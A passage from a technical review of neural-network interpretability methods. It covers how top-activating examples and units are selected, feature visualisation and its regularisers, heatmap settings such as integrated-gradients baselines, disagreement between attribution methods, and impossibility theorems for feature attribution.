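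Papers from 2025 and 2026 follow no common standard for choosing which inputs to show. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* uses the ten tokens with the strongest activation and 15 with zero activation, leaving out everything in between. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) samples 16 examples from above the median. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) draws its active examples from the top tenth and reports that this did slightly better than sampling across the range. For vision models, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) still describes showing the top few images as the existing approach.

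*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* has the most careful scheme of these. It combines up to ten top examples with five from each quarter of the nonzero activations, and tests the descriptions on separate articles. The tests include inputs that activate a similar feature but not the one being described, which are harder to rule out than random text. A description as loose as "foreign languages" would be enough to tell Arabic from random text, but not from Hebrew.

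Top examples also remain common in figures. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, 2024) collected text examples from both the top and lower bands of activation, but most often showed the top ones. The image examples were hand-picked, mainly from Wikimedia Commons, so they show that a feature can respond to such pictures but not what else would activate it.

A fixed sampling rule does not protect against someone who changes the network. Nanfack and colleagues showed that further training can replace the top images for an image classifier's units while barely changing its accuracy. In many cases the ranking of other images changed only moderately, so the new top images were a poor guide to what the unit still did. This matters most when a model's supplier has an interest in how an inspector will interpret it.

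### Which units reach the paper

A researcher who has grids for thousands of units can print only a few. Bricken and colleagues say that they cherry-picked the Arabic and DNA features because these were easy to analyse. Their detailed studies show that such features exist, but not that they are typical. To assess typicality, they scored a random set of features and published examples for every feature online. Before sampling, they excluded 168 features that never activated and 292 that almost never did, so the random set represents only the remaining 89 per cent of the 4,096 features. They regard the 292 as an artefact of training and found almost none of them interpretable.

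Other papers choose units by a stated rule. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares the 100 features whose removal damages the model most with 100 random ones. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) prints examples for all eight of its features that had convincing descriptions but failed to activate on new text written to match those descriptions. For less extreme cases, it prints random samples.

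When researchers show the features with the best interpretability scores, the selection can depend largely on luck, as van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They scored about 250 features at a time on how well a language model's description of each feature predicted its activations, then repeated the scoring with a new random draw of examples from the same text. On three of their four measures, the ten best features in two draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance, which is fewer than one shared feature on average. The mean scores stayed fairly stable, so readers wouldn't see the problem if a paper reported only the mean. The study covers two language models and doesn't test human judgements, but it is a good reason to distrust a figure captioned "our most interpretable features" unless the ranking has been reproduced with a second draw.

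### What choosing the best example does to the evidence

The effect of selection is easiest to calculate for heatmaps. Suppose that heatmaps highlight the object in 80 per cent of images if the model uses the object and in 10 per cent if it does not. If the researcher chooses one image in advance and its heatmap highlights the object, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. A reader who began with even odds should now think it 89 per cent likely that the model uses the object.

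Now suppose that the researcher makes 20 heatmaps and prints only the best. If the model uses the object, at least one heatmap will almost certainly be convincing. If it does not, and the images are independent, the probability of at least one convincing heatmap is 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88. The ratio falls to about 1 / 0.88 ≈ 1.1, so the reader's confidence that the model uses the object should rise only from 50 to 53 per cent. If the researcher prints the best of five, the ratio is still only about 2.4.

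Printing the count recovers the lost evidence. If 16 of 20 randomly chosen images have convincing heatmaps, the ratio is

(0.8 / 0.1)¹⁶ × (0.2 / 0.9)⁴ ≈ 7 × 10¹¹.

If only two of the 20 are convincing, the same calculation gives about 10⁻¹⁰, which is very strong evidence against the claim. But the researcher could print the same single heatmap in both cases.

A ratio of 7 × 10¹¹ is not credible, because it assumes the images are independent. Images from one collection often share a photographer, a background or a way of framing the subject, so whatever makes one heatmap misleading is likely to affect many others. For example, most of the photographs might have the object in the middle, and the heatmap method might favour the middle whatever the model does.

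Suppose that, if the claim is false, there is a 1 per cent chance of such a shared fault, and that the fault would make 80 per cent of the heatmaps convincing. Sixteen convincing heatmaps would then be at least a hundredth as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, so the ratio of the two probabilities could not exceed 100. More photographs of the same kind would not raise that limit, but photographs with the object near the edge could, because they would show whether the heatmap follows the object or stays in the middle.

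## Images synthesised to activate a unit

A researcher who makes a feature visualisation searches all possible images, including ones no camera would produce. Nearly all possible images look like noise, so the researcher has to restrict the search, and the restrictions partly determine how the resulting picture looks.

### The objective and the search

Feature visualisation is also known as activation maximisation. The software looks for the image *x* with the highest value of

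*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)

where *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation, *R*(*x*) is a penalty for something unwanted, such as noise, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The choice of λ alone can decide what the picture shows, as in this example with invented figures:

| Image | Activation | Penalty | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured noise | 40 | 30 | **40** | 10 | −260 |
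| Dog-like fur | 15 | 2 | 15 | **13** | −5 |
| Plain grey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The winner changes from noise to fur to plain grey, although the unit responds to each image in the same way throughout.

The software can't score every possible image, so it starts from random noise and repeats the step

*x* ← *x* + η × (gradient of the objective)

where η is the step size. This usually ends near a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve, although a very different image might score higher. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out, the researcher has to choose the step size and when to stop. There is no principled way to choose the stopping point, according to Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, a critique of the method. For one figure with six pictures, they used the number of steps that looked best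 for each: 512 for three of them, 32 for one and 6 for two.

Researchers also choose what to maximise. To visualise the class "dog", they can maximise its raw score or its probability. The probabilities of all classes add up to 1, so an image can raise the probability of "dog" just by lowering the scores of the other classes. In the 2017 article *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert preferred raw scores because the pictures looked better, though they weren't sure why.

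### Why the plain search produces noise

*Probing the Probes* (2025) compares the high-frequency patterns from an unrestricted search to those in adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them.

Small changes to an image can greatly raise a unit's activation, partly because an image has so many pixels. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. Suppose changing one value by a small amount changes the activation by 0.02 times that amount on average. Changing every value by 0.01 in the favourable direction would then raise the activation by about 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 30. Nothing in the objective requires neighbouring pixels to change together, so the changes need not form an edge or a shape.

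The network's design also affects these images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert trace the checkerboard noise in the gradient to layers that shrink the grid of positions, though they say they don't fully understand it. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) reports a result that fits their account. For early layers of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, a simple version of the method gave clear pictures because the gradient had few layers to pass through.

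According to Explainable Intelligent Systems' essay, also called *Feature Visualization*, nobody has conclusively shown that the noisy patterns are absent from natural photographs. If they are present, a classifier could be using them, and removing the noise would hide this.

### What each restriction changes

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several restrictions to make the pictures easier to recognise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert arrange the methods by how strongly they restrict the image, from no restriction to accepting only real photographs from a dataset.

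The most direct restriction is a penalty on noise. Total variation, a common choice for *R*, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Both smooth the image but also weaken real edges, so a unit that detects fine stripes may look as if it detects a soft patch of colour. Some researchers use a filter that blurs small variations and keeps strong edges.

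Random transformations alter the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit afterwards can build up. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect when the image is altered this way, whereas an eye or a patch of fur keeps it. However, the resulting picture can't show a unit's genuine dependence on exact position or angle.

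With a frequency-based parameterisation, the software adjusts the strengths of wave patterns instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of such patterns, from broad gradations of light to fine ripples. The software scales the strengths so that the broad patterns change faster. It also adjusts combinations of colours that vary independently in photographs. The best possible image stays the same, but the search may arrive at a different local maximum. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought pictures made this way looked much better, and found that they took shape sooner. They couldn't tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also favours certain pictures. MACO, a method from 2023, clearly does restrict the result. As Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) explain in *VITAL*, it fixes the strength of each wave at the value for a typical image and adjusts only where the peaks fall.

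Learned image priors are the strongest restriction on synthesised images short of using real photographs. A prior is an assumption about which images are probable, and a learned prior comes from a second network trained on real images. *DEXTER* (2025), for example, adjusts a text prompt for Stable Diffusion until the generated picture activates the chosen neurons. Such methods give the most lifelike pictures, but a viewer can't easily tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the image generator.

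Researchers often combine restrictions. To visualise the features of a sparse autoencoder, *SALVE* (2025) penalises large pixel values and total variation, and randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image.

Even a simple penalty acts as a prior, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. The image that maximises *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) also maximises

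exp(*a*(*x*)) × exp(−λ*R*(*x*)).

The second factor is how probable the researcher assumes each image to be, which doesn't depend on the unit. The finished picture therefore reflects both that assumption and the unit's response.

They also point out that the highest-scoring image may be unlike nearly all the others that activate the unit. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet almost every real sequence has about 600 heads. Likewise, a feature visualisation may combine every property that raises the activation, although no photograph has them all.

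One of their experiments suggests how much the rest of the objective can affect the picture. They generated pictures to activate a feature while also rewarding a match to a fixed text description. When they raised the text-match score from 4 to 41 and kept the feature's activation between about 16 and 18, the subject of the picture changed. Pictures of quite different subjects can therefore activate a feature about equally, so the activation printed under a picture is not enough to justify a label.

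### Whether networks process these images like photographs

Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can change its feature visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on photographs. In one case, top-1 accuracy (how often the network's first answer is right) fell only from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent. Few networks are likely to have been altered in this way, so they also tested an unaltered InceptionV1.

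They reasoned that if a picture explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats, in the middle layers as well as at the end. They used units in the last layer, because each of these stands for a known class. For every layer, they calculated how similarly two images activate it, using a rank correlation. This is high when the units that respond most to one image also respond most to the other. They made three comparisons:

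- two photographs of the same class, with average similarity *s*
- two photographs of different classes, with average similarity *d*
- a photograph and a feature visualisation of the same class, with average similarity *v*

The normalised score for a layer is (*v* − *d*) / (*s* − *d*). It is 1 if the visualisation resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another (*v* = *s*), and 0 if it resembles them only as much as an unrelated photograph does (*v* = *d*). For example, if *s* = 0.40, *d* = 0.30 and *v* = 0.31 (invented values), the score is 0.1.

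The score was close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in simple properties such as edges, which the early layers detect. But the low scores continued into layers that researchers usually describe as detecting parts of objects.

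A reviewer asked whether the visualisations failed just because they are unusual images. To check, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated *s* and *d* with photographs from two other datasets. One, NINCO, contains only objects outside the 1,000 classes that InceptionV1 was trained to classify. Even in NINCO, two photographs of the same class produced more similar activations than a visualisation and a photograph did, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore doesn't seem to explain the failure, although visualisations may be far more unusual than the NINCO photographs.

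They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, which is broader than their evidence supports. Comparing every pair of images would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they used ten random classes with ten visualisations each. They tested only units in the last layer of one network, using the 2017 method. A picture of a unit in the middle of the network, such as the dog unit 4b:409, might do better or worse.

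The measure also compares activations position by position, across 802,816 activations in InceptionV1's largest layer. Synthesised images often repeat a motif across the whole frame, so they could score low even if they activate the same detectors as a photograph, but in different places. The comparison with *s* allows for some of this, because the object's position also varies between photographs of the same class. Summing each channel's activations over all positions before the comparison would show how much of the gap remains when position is ignored.

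Still, the result is a serious problem for how people usually read these pictures. A viewer who sees a cat's face in a visualisation tends to assume that the network built its response from the same parts as it would for a photograph. For these class units, the test showed little sign of that until late in the network.

### What the extremes reveal about the rest

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a perfect feature visualisation could guarantee. They asked whether a researcher who knew which inputs activate a unit most and least, and the activation each produces, could use this to predict the unit's activation for a new input.

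For example, an image might have a single pixel whose brightness *x* runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two units might have the activations *a*₁(*x*) = *x*⁴ and *a*₂(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *x*)⁴.

| Brightness | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of unit 1 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Activation of unit 2 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.996 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum at black and their maximum at white, so their visualisations are identical. They differ at every brightness in between, as the first responds strongly only to very bright pixels and the second to almost anything that isn't dark. Someone who guessed a response of 0.5 to a mid-grey pixel would be wrong by about 0.44 for either unit, and any other guess would be worse for one of them.

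Their proof uses a more extreme pair of functions. Halfway between the two extreme inputs, one function is still at its minimum and the other has already reached its maximum. Anyone can limit the error to half the range by always guessing the middle of the range. The theorem shows that, for most of the function classes below, no way of interpreting the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error.

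They considered three kinds of prediction: the exact activation, the activation within a small error, and whether the activation is closer to its maximum or its minimum. In the table, "no" means that the visualisation guarantees none of these, and "yes" means that it guarantees all three.

| What the researcher knows about the function | Is prediction possible? |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No |
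| It is a neural network | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimise its average error | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate (Lipschitz) | Only whether it is closer to the maximum or minimum, and only if the rate is low |
| It consists of straight pieces (piecewise affine) | No |
| It never falls as inputs rise, or never rises (monotonic) | No |
| It never rises above a straight line between two of its points (convex) | No |
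| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant (affine) | No |
| It is a straight line with one input (affine) | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

The result for weighted sums is surprising because they are so simple. For example, in a picture with two pixels, one unit's activation could be the brightness of the first pixel, and another's could be 1 minus the brightness of the second. Both reach their maximum when the first pixel is white and the second black, and their minimum when the colours are reversed. But if both pixels are white, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

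Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty could help in this case. Let *a*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*, where *w* is the list of weights, and let *R*(*x*) be the squared distance from a plain grey image *g*. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives

*x* = *g* + *w* / (2λ).

If a unit is a weighted sum of pixels and λ is large enough to keep every pixel within its range, the picture is a scaled copy of the weights, and a reader who knows λ could work out exactly what the unit does. So a penalty can also make a picture more informative. But units in the later layers of a classifier are far from being weighted sums of pixels.

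The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish how often training produces units that share a visualisation but behave differently. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, though they note that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. In earlier experiments, people used such pictures to predict activations better than chance. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out a guarantee, because a picture can still be evidence if misleading units are rare in practice. The theorem also extends to grids of top-ranked dataset examples.

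The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret, but the evidence is mixed. Across 84 units, those whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of the search were somewhat easier for people to interpret (a correlation of 0.36). A second measure of simplicity was unrelated to how easy the units were to interpret.

The paper's recommendations are milder than its title. Geirhos and colleagues regard feature visualisation as useful for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis, and they advise always combining it with other methods, including dataset examples. They say even this combination can fail, citing the top images that Nanfack and colleagues manipulated. They describe their similarity test as necessary but not sufficient, and ask researchers to run it on any new method.

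### Newer methods

Since then, researchers have mostly tried to make the pictures more like photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that MACO did better than two older methods on every measure tested, including how well six other classifiers recognised its pictures. Görgün and colleagues obtained much poorer results for MACO when they compared it with their own method, VITAL.

VITAL matches the synthesised picture to reference photographs instead of maximising the activation directly. The references are either random photographs of a class or the image crops that activate a hidden unit most. VITAL adjusts the picture until each channel in several layers has the same distribution of activations as the references produce. This discourages repetition, because a picture covered in eyes would have too many high activations in an eye channel. For hidden units, VITAL also weights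 each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit, so that the grass behind a bird doesn't appear in the picture for a beak detector.

Görgün and colleagues gave class pictures to ResNet50, the classifier that the pictures were supposed to explain, and to CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text.

| Images | Recognised by ResNet50 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based method of 2017 | 21.3% | 6.7% |
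| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

The first column counts against the older methods. They made each picture to raise the score of one class, but ResNet50 usually assigned it to another. Görgün and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features in the pictures. VITAL's score is less impressive than it looks because its pictures copy statistics from photographs of the right class. VITAL also brings back the problem of choosing a dataset, since different reference photographs could give a different picture for the same unit.

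Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, in a method called EnergyDPS. It doesn't look for a single best image. It draws samples in which the probability of an image is proportional to

*p*(*x*) × exp(β*a*(*x*))

where *p*(*x*) is the generator's estimate of how common the image is and β sets how strongly the unit influences the result. A set of samples can show some of the variety that a single maximum hides. Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random features of the vision model DINOv3, and raters found the EnergyDPS pictures clearer than MACO's. But the average activations were almost the same, 16.2 for EnergyDPS and 16.5 for MACO. The comparison therefore shows which pictures are easier to read, not which are more faithful. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may favour natural-looking pictures and miss unnatural patterns that matter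 to the model.

Neither paper's main experiments include the similarity test, so it is unclear whether these methods would pass it. The closest evidence is Görgün and colleagues' map of ResNet50's activations just before the output. On this map, VITAL's pictures of five dog breeds fall among the real photographs of each breed, while the pictures from the 2017 method gather at one point away from all the photographs. This result is encouraging, but it covers only a late layer, and in InceptionV1 even the older pictures became more like photographs towards the end of the network.

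VITAL has a good chance of passing the test, because its objective rewards activations like those that real photographs produce. For the same reason, passing would be weak evidence that its pictures are faithful. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit might respond only to the grass, while its visualisation shows a realistic cow in a field. The network would process that picture much like a photograph, so the picture would pass the test, but a reader would wrongly label the unit "cow".

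## Settings inside heatmap methods

A heatmap starts from a photograph that the network has already classified, so the analyst doesn't have to search for an image. But researchers define a pixel's contribution to the output in many ways, and most definitions leave settings for the analyst to choose. Some settings change what the heatmap measures, while others affect only how accurately the software computes it.

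### How four methods assign scores

With the plain gradient, the score of pixel *i* is ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ, the rate at which the output *f* changes when the pixel changes slightly. The analyst chooses only which output to explain. But the heatmaps usually look noisy, and the gradient can be zero for a pixel that matters, a problem researchers call saturation. Suppose the output for a one-pixel image is *f*(*x*) = min(4*x*, 1), which rises with the brightness *x* until *x* = 0.25 and then stays at 1. The gradient is then 0 for a white pixel, although making the pixel black would reduce the output to 0.

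A variant called SmoothGrad makes the heatmap less noisy by averaging the gradients of many copies of the photograph, each with different random noise added. The analyst chooses the strength of the noise and the number of copies.

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by comparing the photograph *x* with a baseline *x*′, often a black image. The score of pixel *i* is

φᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα.

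The software fades the baseline into the photograph as α goes from 0 to 1 and averages the pixel's gradient over the fade. It then multiplies this average by the pixel's value in the photograph minus its value in the baseline. In the one-pixel example, the gradient is 4 for the first quarter of the fade and 0 afterwards. The average is 1, so the white pixel scores 1. The scores for all pixels add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness.

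The software calculates the gradient at only a limited number of steps. With two steps, at α = 0.5 and α = 1, it would find a gradient of 0 both times and give the white pixel a score of 0. With ten evenly spaced steps, the score would be 0.8. The analyst can detect this error, because completeness requires a total of 1, and can add steps until the gap is small. Few other settings come with such a check. The straight fade is also a choice, and *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) instead changes the least important pixels first, which leaves less noise outside the object.

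Occlusion makes a heatmap without gradients by covering part of the photograph with a square patch, recording how far the output drops, moving the patch a few pixels and repeating. The analyst chooses the patch's size, how far it moves each time, and its colour, which acts as a baseline.

Grad-CAM scores positions in a hidden layer. For each channel *k*, the software averages the gradient of the output over all positions, which gives a weight *w*ₖ. The score at position *p* is

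max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*p*)),

where *A*ₖ(*p*) is the channel's activation there. The software then stretches the grid of scores over the photograph. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, a study of how settings affect heatmaps, describe methods of this kind as having no settings in principle, but someone has to choose the layer. With the 14 × 14 positions of mixed4c, each score covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide. A layer with 7 × 7 positions gives blocks of 32 × 32. The smooth blob in the printed figure comes from the stretching.

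### Moving the credit between pixels

The choice of baseline can move all the credit from one pixel to another. Suppose an image has two pixels, the first white and the second black, so that *x* = (1, 0), and the output is *f*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂. The gradient is (3, −2) everywhere, so integrated gradients multiplies the first pixel's difference from the baseline by 3 and the second's by −2.

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Score of pixel 1 | Score of pixel 2 | Sum |
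|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Inverted (0, 1) | −2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The output for the image is 3, and the scores in each row correctly add up to the change in output from the baseline. But the first row alone suggests that the output depends on the first pixel, and the second row alone suggests the opposite. Occlusion with a one-pixel black or white patch gives the same scores as the first two rows.

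A pixel that matches the baseline always scores 0, because the first factor in the formula is 0. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) applied integrated gradients with 500 steps to a classifier called Inception V4. With a black baseline, the heatmap for a photograph of a killer whale therefore did not highlight the black parts of the whale. They also describe a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading and the baseline were both 0, the method would attribute none of the model's warning to blood sugar, although such a reading would be fatal.

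A baseline is supposed to represent missing information, and they compared several ways of doing that.

| Baseline | Drawback |
|---|---|
| One constant colour | Pixels of that colour get no credit |
| The valid image furthest from the photograph | It still contains much information about the photograph |
| A blurred copy | It favours fine detail over smooth areas |
| Random noise | Some pixels match the noise by chance, unless the analyst averages over many samples |
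| Training photographs, averaged | The scores need more samples to settle |

To compare the baselines, the researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 photographs and measured how much the network's output fell. Uniform noise and training photographs did better than most of the other baselines. But the blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that such a test can favour a baseline that represents missing pixels in the same way as the test. The researchers did not name a best baseline, and they warned against choosing the one whose heatmap best outlines the object, because that assumes that the network uses the object.

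Later work has not settled the matter. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that averaging over training photographs often assigns too much importance to irrelevant background. That would be a serious fault for someone checking whether a classifier relies on the grass behind a cow.

### How far the other settings change a heatmap

Bansal and colleagues took 1,735 photographs that four classifiers all labelled correctly. The classifiers were ordinary and robust versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, where "robust" means trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to the input. For each photograph, they made a reference heatmap, changed one setting, made a second heatmap, and measured the structural similarity of the two, which is 1 if they are identical.

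Their study includes two methods that hide parts of the photograph in other ways. LIME hides random sets of small regions and uses the results to estimate how much each region contributes to the network's score. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest area it can blur to make that score fall sharply.

| Setting changed | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
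| LIME: random seed | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Occlusion: patch of 5 to 53 pixels instead of 29 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad: 100 to 800 copies instead of 50 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Meaningful Perturbation: random seed | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Occlusion: patch of 52 or 54 pixels instead of 53 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first row is the most worrying. A random seed only determines which random numbers the software draws, yet changing it altered LIME's heatmaps about as much as a large change of patch size altered GoogLeNet's occlusion maps. The SmoothGrad row is less serious than it appears, because the heatmaps often looked stable and the differences matter mainly to someone who needs precise values for individual pixels.

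Patch size has a more direct effect on what a viewer sees. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball 19 pixels wide on a black background and ran occlusion with patches of 5 to 53 pixels. The highlighted square grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels gave blank heatmaps, because hiding so little of the ball barely changed the output. The size of a highlighted area may therefore depend more on the patch than on the network.

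The instability comes partly from the network. The robust classifiers' heatmaps hardly changed when SmoothGrad averaged more noisy copies of the image, presumably because these classifiers' gradients vary less from one copy to the next. The robust classifiers were also less accurate, at 51 and 56 per cent against 69 and 76 per cent for the ordinary versions.

Smoothing can also hide differences between networks. As SmoothGrad used more copies, the heatmaps for the ordinary ResNet-50 became up to about 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradients of the robust ResNet-50. A viewer who compared them might conclude that two quite different classifiers worked in much the same way.

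Averages over a dataset don't show how much individual heatmaps depend on the random seed. For LIME, changing the number of regions moved one average accuracy score about 130 times as much as changing the seed did. The seed hardly affects the average because gains on some photographs offset losses on others, but this offsetting doesn't make a single heatmap more reliable.

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) extends this kind of study to methods that attribute a model's output to training examples instead of pixels. It scores each setting against 50 independently retrained models, so the analyst has a reason to prefer one setting over another. By contrast, Bansal and colleagues had no agreed reference for the correct heatmap of a photograph.

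### When methods disagree

Analysts also choose between methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Most said two methods disagreed if they gave different top inputs, ranked the inputs differently or gave an input opposite signs.

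The researchers then compared six methods on tables, text and photographs. For photographs, the rank correlation between the pixel scores of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, so one ranking is almost useless for predicting the other. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both score larger regions, had a correlation of 0.90. (KernelSHAP estimates an input's average effect when it is added to different combinations of the other inputs.) But both methods work by hiding regions and could share the same error, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are accurate.

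The formulas explain some of the disagreement. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the input's difference from the baseline, and SmoothGrad doesn't. In the two-pixel example, the gradient is (3, −2) with or without smoothing, but integrated gradients with a black baseline gives (3, 0). Krishna and colleagues found the same split in data on criminal defendants. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradient times input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly.

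To find out how people deal with such conflicts, the researchers showed 24 or 25 participants (the paper gives both numbers) pairs of explanations for the same prediction about a defendant. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When the explanations disagreed and KernelSHAP was one of the options, participants chose it 66.7 per cent of the time. Always using one method at least limits the analyst's discretion. Choosing whichever method gives the most convincing heatmap would weaken the evidence, just as printing the best of 20 would.

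*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree more. This training could make a model easier to explain, but it doesn't show which method was right about the original model, and methods can agree and still be wrong.

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested a wider range of methods on tables of data, changing the data instead of the settings. Explanations were often less stable than the predictions, and more accurate models did not have more stable explanations. No method was the most stable on every dataset. The study doesn't cover images, but it gives no reason to think an analyst can solve the problem by choosing the right method.

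### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues asked whether a user can infer from a score how the output would respond if an input changed. For example, a user might want to know whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, or whether the output depends on the pixel at all.

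The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

It also makes two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the small range around the input that the user is asking about, as a black baseline usually does. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any given way inside that range and vary freely outside it, a condition that ordinary neural networks of moderate size satisfy.

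A one-pixel example shows why the theorem holds. Let the pixel's brightness be 0.5 and the baseline be black, and consider three possible models:

- *f*₁(*x*) = 2*x*² − *x*, which rises at 0.5
- *f*₂(*x*) = *x* − 2*x*², which falls at 0.5
- *f*₃(*x*) = 0, which is flat

All three models output 0 at the baseline and 0 at the pixel's actual brightness. Because the image has only one pixel, completeness requires that pixel's score to equal the change in output, so every complete method gives 0 for all three. The user can't tell from the score whether brightening the pixel would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Linearity extends the argument to larger images, because when a model depends on only one pixel, that pixel must get the same score as in the one-pixel case.

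The general result concerns any rule for deciding between two hypotheses about the model from the score alone. Let *sensitivity* be the rule's lowest chance of detecting the behaviour in any model that has it, and *specificity* its lowest chance of correctly reporting that the behaviour is absent. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than tossing a coin without looking at the heatmap.

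Like the theorem about feature visualisations, this is a worst-case result, so it leaves open how often scores mislead for networks that people train in practice. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of one-input functions with a random coefficient and a certain range of baselines, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested the scores on 20 examples per network. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

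The image results deserve some caution because the networks were small classifiers of digits, clothes and simple objects, and the tests changed one pixel at a time. People usually look at a heatmap to learn about a region, such as the grass behind a cow, and scores that are useless for single pixels could still be informative for regions. The theorem extends to groups of inputs, so the methods have no guarantee for regions either, but the experiments don't show how badly they do there.

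The theorem doesn't rule out every reliable approach. The plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, and most methods recover a linear model correctly. An analyst who knows more about the network may be able to exclude the misleading cases. A user can also skip the scores and query the network directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a change of more than 0.01 in the output when one pixel changes by up to 0.05. By the paper's formula, five random queries detect the change with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent, with no false alarms. For ten pixels together, a similar guarantee takes roughly 20,000 queries.

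*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies when inputs are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are. Equally good models can then rely on different inputs, and no ranking of the inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. (Here "complete" describes a ranking, so it has nothing to do with sums.)

### Different baselines answer different questions

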